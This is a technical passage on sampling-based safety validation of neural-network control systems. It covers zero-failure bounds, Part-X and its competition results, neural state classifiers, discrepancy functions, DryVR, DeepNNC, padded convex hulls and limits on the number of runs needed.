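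### Existence, rarity in the test and rarity in use

The bound supports only the claim that counterexamples are rare under the sampling distribution. It does not establish that no counterexample exists or that failures are rare in use, though people often treat the three claims as one.

A system can have a failure that a large batch of random runs misses. In an F-16 experiment reported in *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021), 250,000 uniform random runs from a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet produced no crash, which limits the probability that such a run crashes to 0.0012 per cent, but a guided search found a crash in 4 of 50 attempts.

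A failure that is rare in uniform sampling may be common in use, because real systems don't start from uniformly distributed states. The controller in the earlier example fails only when all four starting variables are in the top tenth of their ranges, which is 0.01 per cent of the initial set. A batch of 1,000 uniform runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing this region. In operation, the four variables may tend to be high together, for instance because they all rise with traffic speed. If one journey in five starts in that region, the controller fails 2,000 times as often in use as under uniform sampling.

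If no region is more than K times as likely in use as under the sampling distribution, the failure rate in use is at most K times the hit probability. With K = 10, 1,000 clean runs limit the failure rate to 3 per cent. With K = 2,000, the limit is 600 per cent, which is uninformative. Even if the sampling distribution matches use exactly, the failure rate may still be too high for a large fleet. At 10,000 starts a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent means 30 failures a day.

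The rarity of violations in random runs doesn't protect a system from an adversary who can choose its starting state or inputs, such as a car's throttle. In the falsification competition, the ten uniform random trials on AT1, which limits a car's speed, add up to 15,000 clean runs with prescribed inputs. These runs imply that at most 0.02 per cent of inputs violate the limit, yet GLLMPro, which is guided by a language model, found a violation with its first run every time.

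Disturbances can widen the gap further. Suppose a vehicle fails from every permitted starting state if a disturbance stays at its maximum for all 50 control periods, and never fails otherwise. If each run picks the minimum or maximum at random in every period, a run's chance of a violation is one in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion, so a clean batch is practically certain.

### Part-X and its estimate of the violating volume

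Guided searches find violations that uniform runs miss, but the zero-failure bound does not apply to them. Part-X, the method behind the F-16 result, tries to fill this gap by estimating how much of the search space violates the requirement. It works as follows:

1. Simulate runs spread over a region, and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation, to their robustness values.
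2. Add runs where the model expects the greatest improvement on the lowest value so far, and update the model.
3. Use the model to estimate a cautious lower limit on the region's smallest value and a cautious upper limit on its largest.
4. Label the region "satisfying" if the lower limit is above zero and "violating" if the upper limit is below zero. Otherwise, cut it in half and treat each half in the same way.
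5. Keep spending some runs on labelled regions, especially where the model still predicts a chance of violation, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or no region is left to split, and add up the volume where the models predict a violation.

The procedure resembles cell splitting in reachability analysis, but its labels come from predictions instead of sound enclosures. If a narrow spike of violations lies between the sampled points, the model is fitted only to the smooth values around it and may label the region satisfying with high confidence. Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the mislabelled volume, but they assume that the model's parameters are known, that the initial points give a model that passes cross-validation, and that the robustness value is smooth within subregions, which nobody can check from samples alone.

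On three standard test functions, the estimates were within 4 per cent of those from uniform sampling. The F-16 results, from 50 repeats of each method at each altitude, show what happens as the violating region shrinks.

| Starting altitude, feet | Part-X: repeats with a crash | Part-X: estimated share | Uniform: repeats with a crash | Uniform: estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300.0 | 50 | 2.1% | 50 | 2.1% |
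| 2,338.0 | 35 | 0.015% | 15 | 0.007% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0.010% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,400.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shares above are the volumes reported in the paper divided by the volume of the competition's initial set. The two methods agree when 2 per cent of starts crash. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X finds crashes that uniform sampling misses, but it overestimates their share, which is at least safer than underestimating it. Its estimate of 0.010 per cent would have meant about 26 crashes in the 250,000 uniform runs, and there were none.

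In the competition, Part-X made the opposite error. For each requirement, Khandait and colleagues give lower and upper 95 per cent bounds on the share of inputs that violate it. The requirement CCx is that all four gaps in a line of five cars stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. With free inputs, Part-X found violations of CCx in nine of ten trials, and the validator confirmed all nine, yet both printed bounds are zero.

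With prescribed inputs, both bounds are also zero for CCx and for AT52, the second-gear requirement, although Part-X found a violation of each in all ten trials. Uniform random search took 74.1 runs on average to find a violation of AT52, so the true share of violating inputs must be roughly 1.3 per cent. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse the bounds in depth.

Pedrielli and colleagues calculate such bounds from the spread of the estimates across repeats, which suggests an explanation. If the models predict no violating volume in any trial, the average and the spread are both zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The interval measures how well the repeats agree, and they can all be wrong in the same way. On AT52 the robustness value depends on gear changes, so it can jump abruptly, and a smooth model fits such jumps poorly. This would account for the zeros, but nobody has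 published a diagnosis.

A simple check would have caught the problem. Part-X assumes that the robustness value changes continuously around almost every point, so a run that clearly breaks the requirement should have other violating inputs close to it. Their volume may be tiny but isn't zero, so a tool that has confirmed a violation should never report an upper bound of zero on that volume.

### Why the F-16 results are hard to compare

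On the competition's F-16 problem, Part-X found no crash and again reported zero for both bounds, although every tool in the main results table found a crash in every trial. If all the tools tested the same problem, which has to be checked first, Part-X seems to have missed a crash that was easy to find, despite having up to 2,000 runs per trial.

Part-X's figures already appear in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022), where the only other F-16 result is also zero out of ten. *ARCH-COMP 2023* (Menghi et al., 2023) listed two tools that found crashes, in ten and seven trials respectively. Entrants used different computers and versions of the simulation software, and Ernst and colleagues had already caught some mismatched model versions. The competition's validator does not support the F-16, so it could not have detected a mismatch in that model.

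The starting angles probably match. The 2021 Part-X paper lists pitch and yaw ranges that differ from the competition's, but Ernst and colleagues explain that the competition's 2019 report had printed those same ranges by mistake. The results fit the correct ranges, for which the uniform volume at 2,338.0 feet corresponds to 18 crashes, which agrees well with the 15 repeats that found one. The misprinted ranges would give 45 crashes, far too many for only 15 repeats to have found one.

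The starting altitude is the more serious gap, because neither the 2022 nor the 2026 report gives it. In the experiments by Pedrielli and colleagues, raising the aircraft by 38 feet reduced the crashing share from 2.1 per cent to 0.007 per cent. A small difference in altitude could explain why one tool found no violations while the others found them easily. The F-16 zeros are therefore weak evidence of a fault in Part-X, and they do not support a claim that the aircraft is safe. The CCx and AT52 zeros are much stronger evidence of a fault, because the violations and the bounds come from the same trials.

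### Classifiers that predict which starts are unsafe

Another approach uses simulated runs to learn which starting states are dangerous. In *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017), Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether a system will reach an unsafe state within a time limit. A trained network makes a prediction in about a millisecond. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues tested the method, by then called neural state classification, on six systems. The best classifier for each system correctly labelled 99.25 to 99.98 per cent of the test states. False "safe" labels made up at most 0.33 per cent of the states, and at most 0.15 per cent after tuning.

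These rates are shares of all test states, not just of the unsafe ones. If 1 per cent of states are unsafe, a rate of 0.15 per cent means the classifier misses 15 per cent of the unsafe states. Like a clean batch of runs, a measured rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. With no false "safe" labels among 20,000 independent test states, the true rate could still be 0.015 per cent.

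Phan and colleagues measure the errors on fresh states not used in training. This matters because one of their tuning methods searches for states that the classifier wrongly labels "safe" and retrains it on them, much as an engineer might retrain a controller on failed starts. They also match the sampling to the intended use, either sampling states uniformly or using "dynamics-aware" sampling, which favours states that the system is likely to visit.

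A clean batch is a poor training set for a classifier that predicts safety. Every run is labeled "safe", so a classifier that always outputs "safe" would fit the data perfectly. Phan and colleagues collect unsafe examples by simulating backwards from the unsafe region. If a controller has a limited initial set, many of these examples may lie outside it, but they can still help the classifier learn to recognize unsafe cases.

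In 2019, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues extended the method in *Neural Predictive Monitoring*. They attached a statistical measure of uncertainty to each label so that a user can reject the predictions most likely to be wrong.

A false "safe" label can cause a wrong verdict only if the tool skips the proof for states with that label. Suppose a tool divides the initial set into 1,000 cells and a classifier labels 900 of them safe. If the tool simulates the other 100 first and then runs reachability analysis on all 1,000, a wrong label may delay the discovery of a counterexample but can't change the verdict. If the tool analyses only the 100 suspicious cells, the other 900 are only predicted to be safe. The correct verdict for the whole set is then "unknown", however accurate the classifier was in tests.

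### The case for sampling when no proof is feasible

If engineers required a proof in every case, they could say nothing about many systems. Reachability tools need equations in a form they support, and they can fail even on small networks, as they did on CartPole. Lew and colleagues argue that sampling is a trustworthy baseline for offline validation when the system is complex and no tractable algorithm exists. Engineers need only a simulator to run a batch, and the bound from a clean batch does not loosen as the network grows.

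Sampling can also test the real machine, which a proof about the model cannot do. In the racing-car tests by Ivanov and colleagues, about one real run in ten was unsafe even under the better conditions. At that rate, 30 independent real runs would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe run.

These are good reasons to accept a stated probability bound as evidence if an occasional failure is tolerable. The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more simulation time is needed. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, the 3 million clean runs needed for a limit of one in a million take about eight hours. A limit of one in a billion takes nearly a year. A low average rate is not enough on its own where a single failure could kill someone or an adversary could choose the conditions.

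With a partial proof, the same number of clean runs gives a tighter bound on failures. For the controller with the spike, the crude set computation left 40 per cent of the initial set unproved. If 1,000 uniform runs from that part were all clean, then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of it would fail, which is 0.12 per cent of the whole initial set.

### Wording for a report

An accurate report states what the tester drew, when the tester fixed the plan and what the bound refers to. For a batch of 1,000 runs, it could read:

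> After training, we drew 1,000 starting states independently and uniformly from the initial set. We had fixed this number in advance. All the simulations finished, and none violated the requirement when checked every 0.01 seconds. With 95 per cent confidence, a start drawn in this way has at most a 0.3 per cent chance of producing a violation that our check would detect. Counterexamples may still exist, and we have not estimated the failure rate in use.

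If the model includes disturbances, the report should also describe how the tester drew them, because the bound applies to starting states and disturbances together. If earlier versions of the controller failed the test, the report should give the number of attempts and adjust the bound. It should describe corner runs and guided runs in a separate sentence, giving their number and lowest robustness value but no probability.

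Some common descriptions of a clean batch overstate the result. "Verified by simulation" suggests a proof. "99.7 per cent safe" presents an upper bound on the hit probability as a measured safety rate, and omits both the confidence level and the distribution. "No counterexamples exist" is wrong unless a sound method has covered every permitted start and disturbance. "No violation found in 1,000 uniform random runs" is accurate and gives the reader the number needed to calculate the bound.

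## When sampled runs can be turned into a guarantee

A single run can also limit where trajectories from nearby initial states can go, if there is a proven bound on how far apart the trajectories can move. A finite number of runs can then cover the whole initial set, giving a proof instead of a limit on the hit probability.

### From one run to its neighbourhood

Suppose the closed loop follows x' = F(x), and F has Lipschitz constant L, so the rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Two runs that start a distance r apart are then at most r·e^(LT) apart at any time up to T. If one run stays at least m away from the unsafe region up to time T, every run that starts within m·e^(−LT) of the first run's starting state is also safe up to time T.

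For example, if m = 0.1, L = 1 and T = 2, each run covers starts up to 0.1/e² ≈ 0.0135 away. If distance is the largest difference in any one variable, each run covers a cube with sides of 0.027. When every variable can start up to 0.1 above or below its central value, the possible starts form a box with sides of 0.2, so covering it takes eight runs per dimension.

| Dimensions | Runs needed | Time at a hundredth of a second per run |
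|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | under a tenth of a second |
| 4 | 4,096 | 41 seconds |
| 6 | 262,144 | 44 minutes |
| 12 | about 69 billion | 22 years |

A longer time limit also adds to the cost. In four dimensions, each extra second multiplies the number of runs by about 55.

The starts need not form a grid, but random ones cover the box much less efficiently. If each side of the box is cut into 15 parts, any two starts in the same cell are close enough. In four dimensions this gives 50,625 cells, and about 700,000 uniform draws give a 95 per cent chance of hitting them all. Anyone can check afterwards whether the runs cover the box. If they do, the proof holds with certainty, even though the starts were random.

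Learned controllers make L hard to keep small. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove a bound for a network that holds its output between readings. Over one control period of length δ, the distance between two runs grows by at most the factor

(1 + L_u·L_n·δ)·e^(L_x·δ)

Here L_x and L_u limit how strongly the plant's rate of change depends on the state and on the control input, and L_n is the network's Lipschitz constant. With L_u = 1, L_n = 10 and δ = 0.1, the first part alone doubles the distance every period. Over the 50 periods of the cruise-control problem, that allows growth by a factor of about 10^15. The bound assumes that the controller always drives runs apart at the maximum rate these constants allow, whereas a good controller brings them closer together.

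### Discrepancy functions

A discrepancy function is a proved upper bound on the distance between two runs. The bound depends on their starting states and the elapsed time, and it must shrink to zero as the distance between the starting states does. The Lipschitz bound is the crudest example. For linear systems, a program can find better ones by solving a set of equations, according to *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations* (2014).

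Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, extend this to nonlinear systems. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the initial set with balls, and simulate from the centre of each, with a bound on the numerical error.
2. Compute how far any other run from the ball can drift from the simulated one, and widen the simulated run by that amount.
3. Compare the widened run with the unsafe region, as in other reachability analysis.
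4. Replace each undecided ball with smaller ones and repeat.

Step 2 divides the run into short time steps. For each one, the algorithm uses the Lipschitz constant L to compute a rough enclosure of the states, then bounds the fastest rate at which two states in that enclosure can separate. This rate is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian, the matrix of F's partial derivatives. It can be far below L, and it is negative where runs converge.

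Fan and Mitra illustrate the gain with the system x' = 3y, y' = −x, whose runs trace ellipses around the origin. Changing coordinates to turn the ellipses into circles improves the bound further.

| Source of the bound | Largest growth over 2 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, 3 | 403 | about 10 trillion |
| Fastest separation rate, 1 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| Separation rate after changing coordinates | 1.73 | 1.73 |

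On a four-dimensional robot arm, the change of coordinates reduced the number of runs from 1,159 to 81. The number also depends on how close the system comes to the unsafe region. In another test on the arm, the algorithm checked whether an angle stayed below a limit. It proved this with 5 runs for a limit of 3, 17 for 2.18 and 161 for 2.15, and disproved it with 45 runs for 2.14.

The size of the initial set matters just as much. For a seven-dimensional model of a fixed-wing drone, 257 runs were enough when the initial set had a diameter of 40, but a diameter of 50 took 24,001 runs and 25 minutes. A 28-dimensional linear helicopter model with a very small initial set took only 585 runs. High-dimensional systems therefore don't always need many runs, although Goyal and Duggirala warn that the number such methods need may grow exponentially with dimension.

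The guarantee is absolute if the simulations come with true error bounds. Fan and Mitra's experiments used MATLAB's standard solver and treated its error tolerance as the bound, so they don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. None of their test systems has a neural-network controller. The theorem also requires smooth equations, and a ReLU network is not smooth where a unit switches on or off.

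Researchers have more recently tried to prove that the closed loop is contracting, meaning that the distance between any two runs shrinks over time. In the example above, if distances never grew, one run from the centre with a margin of 0.1 would be enough to prove the whole box safe in any number of dimensions. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller together with a measure of distance and verifies contraction as part of the training. The method produced a provably contracting controller for an inverted pendulum.

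*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach for systems that move in steps, using the network verifier α,β-CROWN. According to the paper, the conditions to verify are matrix inequalities, which become too hard in higher dimensions. These proofs are also absolute, but converting the special distance back into the ordinary one usually loosens the bound by a constant factor, like the 1.73 in the table.

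### Bounds learned from runs

Fan and Mitra's method requires the system's equations. Engineers often have only a simulator, such as a large Simulink model of a car, and can then only estimate how fast runs separate. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes a tool for each situation. C2E2 computes its discrepancy function from the model's equations, and DryVR learns one from simulated runs.

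Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, look for two numbers, K and γ, such that two runs starting a distance r apart are never more than r·K·e^(γt) apart at time t. They simulate runs from a handful of random starts. For each pair of runs and each time, they compute the logarithm of the ratio of the current distance to the starting distance. With these values plotted against time, they find the straight line that lies on or above all the points and is lowest at the time limit. The slope of the line is γ, and its height at time zero is ln K.

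DryVR's guarantee is that if the line is fitted to at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random points, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is too low for less than a share ε of all possible points. For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, that is 300 points. The proof assumes that the line was chosen before the points were drawn. However, the method adjusts two numbers to fit the points, and the standard result for such fits requires 473 points. Both results also assume that the points are independent, whereas DryVR takes many points from the same few runs.

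In tests on dozens of driving modes, bounds that DryVR learned from more than 10 runs held for 96 per cent of the points in 1,000 fresh runs, and bounds learned from more than 20 held for over 99.9 per cent. That is impressive for so few runs, but the dangerous runs may be among those that break the bounds. Fan and colleagues state that a verdict of "safe" is sound if the learned bounds are correct, so DryVR's guarantee depends on an estimate.

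DryVR also tries random runs before its reachability analysis and stops if one is unsafe. In a lane-merging scenario with three cars, it took 198 seconds to declare one initial set safe and 21 seconds to find a counterexample in another.

### How an estimated bound fails

The original two-neuron example shows what can go wrong. Suppose someone simulates ten evenly spaced starts, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every run halves the state, so the slope between any two outcomes is 0.5. The highest next state is 0.475, from the start at 0.95. Extending the slope to the end of the initial set gives a worst outcome of 0.5, far below the limit of 1.2. If the slope were 0.5 everywhere, a single run would prove every start safe.

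In fact, the slope beyond 0.95 is 20.5, and a run from 1 would end at 1.5, but none of the ten runs started above 0.95. With the true slope, the same runs prove about 90 per cent of the initial set safe. The run from 0.95 covers starts up to 0.9854, exactly where the counterexamples begin, so the strip above that correctly stays unproved.

More runs are of limited help, because the slope between two runs is an average over the gap between them. The starts 0.5 and 1 give a slope of 2.5. To measure 20.5, both starts must be above 0.95, and 20 uniform draws include two such starts only about 26 per cent of the time. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor doesn't solve the problem either, because the factor would have to be 41 here and the ten runs give no reason to choose one that large.

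Neural networks are prone to this failure. If a system's slope can change only gradually, closely spaced samples limit how steep it can be between them. In a ReLU network, however, the slope jumps wherever a unit switches, and a large weight makes the jump large. A proved bound can be computed from the weights without any runs. In the example, adding up their sizes gives 1.5 + 1 + 20 = 22.5, which is close to the true 20.5. For a deep network, the simplest such bound multiplies together the largest possible stretch of each layer and can be far too high. If each of five layers can stretch distances threefold, the bound is 243, even if the network never stretches any distance that much.

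### Lipschitz optimisation with DeepNNC

DeepNNC, the tool from Zhang and colleagues, needs only a simulator and a slope bound. For a chosen time, it looks for the lowest and highest value that each state variable can take. The search for a highest value over one uncertain starting variable works like this:

1. Simulate from both ends of the starting range.
2. For each gap between neighbouring starts, use the slope bound to compute the highest value the outcome could reach in between.
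3. Simulate from the point where the highest of these possible peaks would lie, which divides that gap in two.
4. Stop when the highest possible value is within a chosen tolerance of the highest value found.

If the slope bound is proved, the guarantee is absolute, because the highest possible value is a valid upper bound even if the search stops early. DeepNNC handles several variables by nesting one search inside another, so ten steps per variable would take a million runs for six variables.

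DeepNNC estimates the slope bound by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring runs by a factor greater than 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true slope, but their argument relies on the limit of infinitely many subintervals. The paper's soundness theorem assumes that the bound is large enough, so the guarantee from a finite search is conditional on the estimate being large enough.

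The search would succeed at once on the original two-neuron example, because it begins at the ends of the range and finds 1.5. It can fail on the controller with a spike between 0.6 and 0.7. With a factor of 2, it tries starting points of 0, 1, 0.75 and 0.5625, and all the others it tries are above 0.75. Every slope it measures is 0.5, so it gives an upper bound of about 0.5 for the next state, although the true peak is 1.325.

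The estimate makes the method fast. On six test problems, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds. On average it was 37 times as fast as Sherlock, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 768 times as fast as ReachNN*, three tools that compute sound enclosures. Its sets were smaller than those of Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*. In five problems they were about two to three times as large as the area that 1,000 simulated grid points covered, and in the sixth they were 26 times as large. The sets contained all the simulated states, though the grid could have missed a spike.

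Zhang and colleagues also applied DeepNNC to the competition's airplane, letting each of the six starting values that vary range from 0.9 to 1. The computed set for one of the angles lay entirely above its permitted range. If the slope estimate was right, every start in those ranges is a counterexample.

### The padded convex hull

The method of Lew and colleagues relies on chance as well as on a slope bound. The enlarged shape that it draws around the simulated outcomes is their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them, padded by a distance ε. The padded hull contains the whole reachable set at the chosen time with high probability if three conditions hold:

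- The outcome changes by at most L times the change in the starting state, and L is known.
- The random draws have at least a known minimum chance of landing near each point on the boundary of the initial set.
- The boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the initial set.

The proof is a covering argument. Let the initial set be a square with sides of 0.5, and take ε = 0.02 and L = 1. If every boundary point has a simulated start within ε/L, or 0.02, padding the outcomes by ε covers the rest. The boundary is 2 units long, so 100 discs with a radius of 0.01 cover it, and each contains 1 per cent of its length. A uniform draw from the boundary misses a given disc with probability 0.99. The chance that 1,400 draws miss any of the discs is therefore at most

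100 × 0.99^1400 ≈ 0.00008

This agrees with the figure Lew and colleagues give for a linear plant controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, where 1,400 starting points on the boundary were enough for a probability of at least 99.99 per cent.

The guarantee is probabilistic, and it holds only if L is right. If L were 20.5 instead of 1, the same argument would require about 34,500 runs, and 1,400 runs would give no guarantee. Estimating L from the runs makes the guarantee also conditional on that estimate.

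In return, the method avoids the growth seen in set-based analysis over many control periods. Over nine steps, its sets for the small network were tighter than those of ReachLP, a sound tool, even when ReachLP split the initial set into 16 parts. It was also fast enough to run inside a controller ten times a second, with 1,000 samples each time, on a spacecraft-like robot that floats over a table.

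A convex hull can be too large no matter how many samples are taken. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left from some starts and on the right from others, the hull of its positions covers the obstacle, so the method cannot show that the controller is safe even if it is.

### How many runs any such method needs

Two recent papers replace the hull with an estimate of the reachable set itself. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many independent runs are needed to estimate every part of the set to within a distance r. Keeping the missed probability small is not enough, because a thin part of the set may have almost no probability and still reach far into the unsafe region.

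Let n be the number of dimensions and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. With uniform draws, the number of runs that suffices grows roughly as

(e^(LT)·R/r)^n

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on n. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method of estimating the set from the end points of independent runs can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose that e^(LT)·R is 20 times r and that the estimate may fail at most 5 per cent of the time. Any such method then needs at least about 11,500 runs in four dimensions and over a trillion in twelve. The number that provably suffices in four dimensions is about 950 million, so the formulas describe the growth well but are a poor guide to how many runs to order.

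The theorem from July requires an initial set without outward corners, which excludes the boxes that most verification problems use. In October, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Corners are hard to sample because little of the set lies near them. A small ball centred on a corner of a box has only 1/16 of its volume inside the box in four dimensions, and 1/4,096 in twelve. The newer result also replaces L with a rate that can be negative, so a contracting system needs fewer runs as the time limit grows. The number of runs still increases exponentially with the dimension. Both guarantees are probabilistic and require a known limit on how fast runs separate.

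The lower limit on the number of runs applies to independent draws, so a method that chooses each start based on earlier results might do better. On a simulated robot arm, a guided choice of starts improved accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the dimension rose. The limit also assumes that the method uses only the end points and a few general constants. Reachability analysis also uses the equations and the network's weights, which is how CORA could verify the 12-dimensional quadrotor problem.
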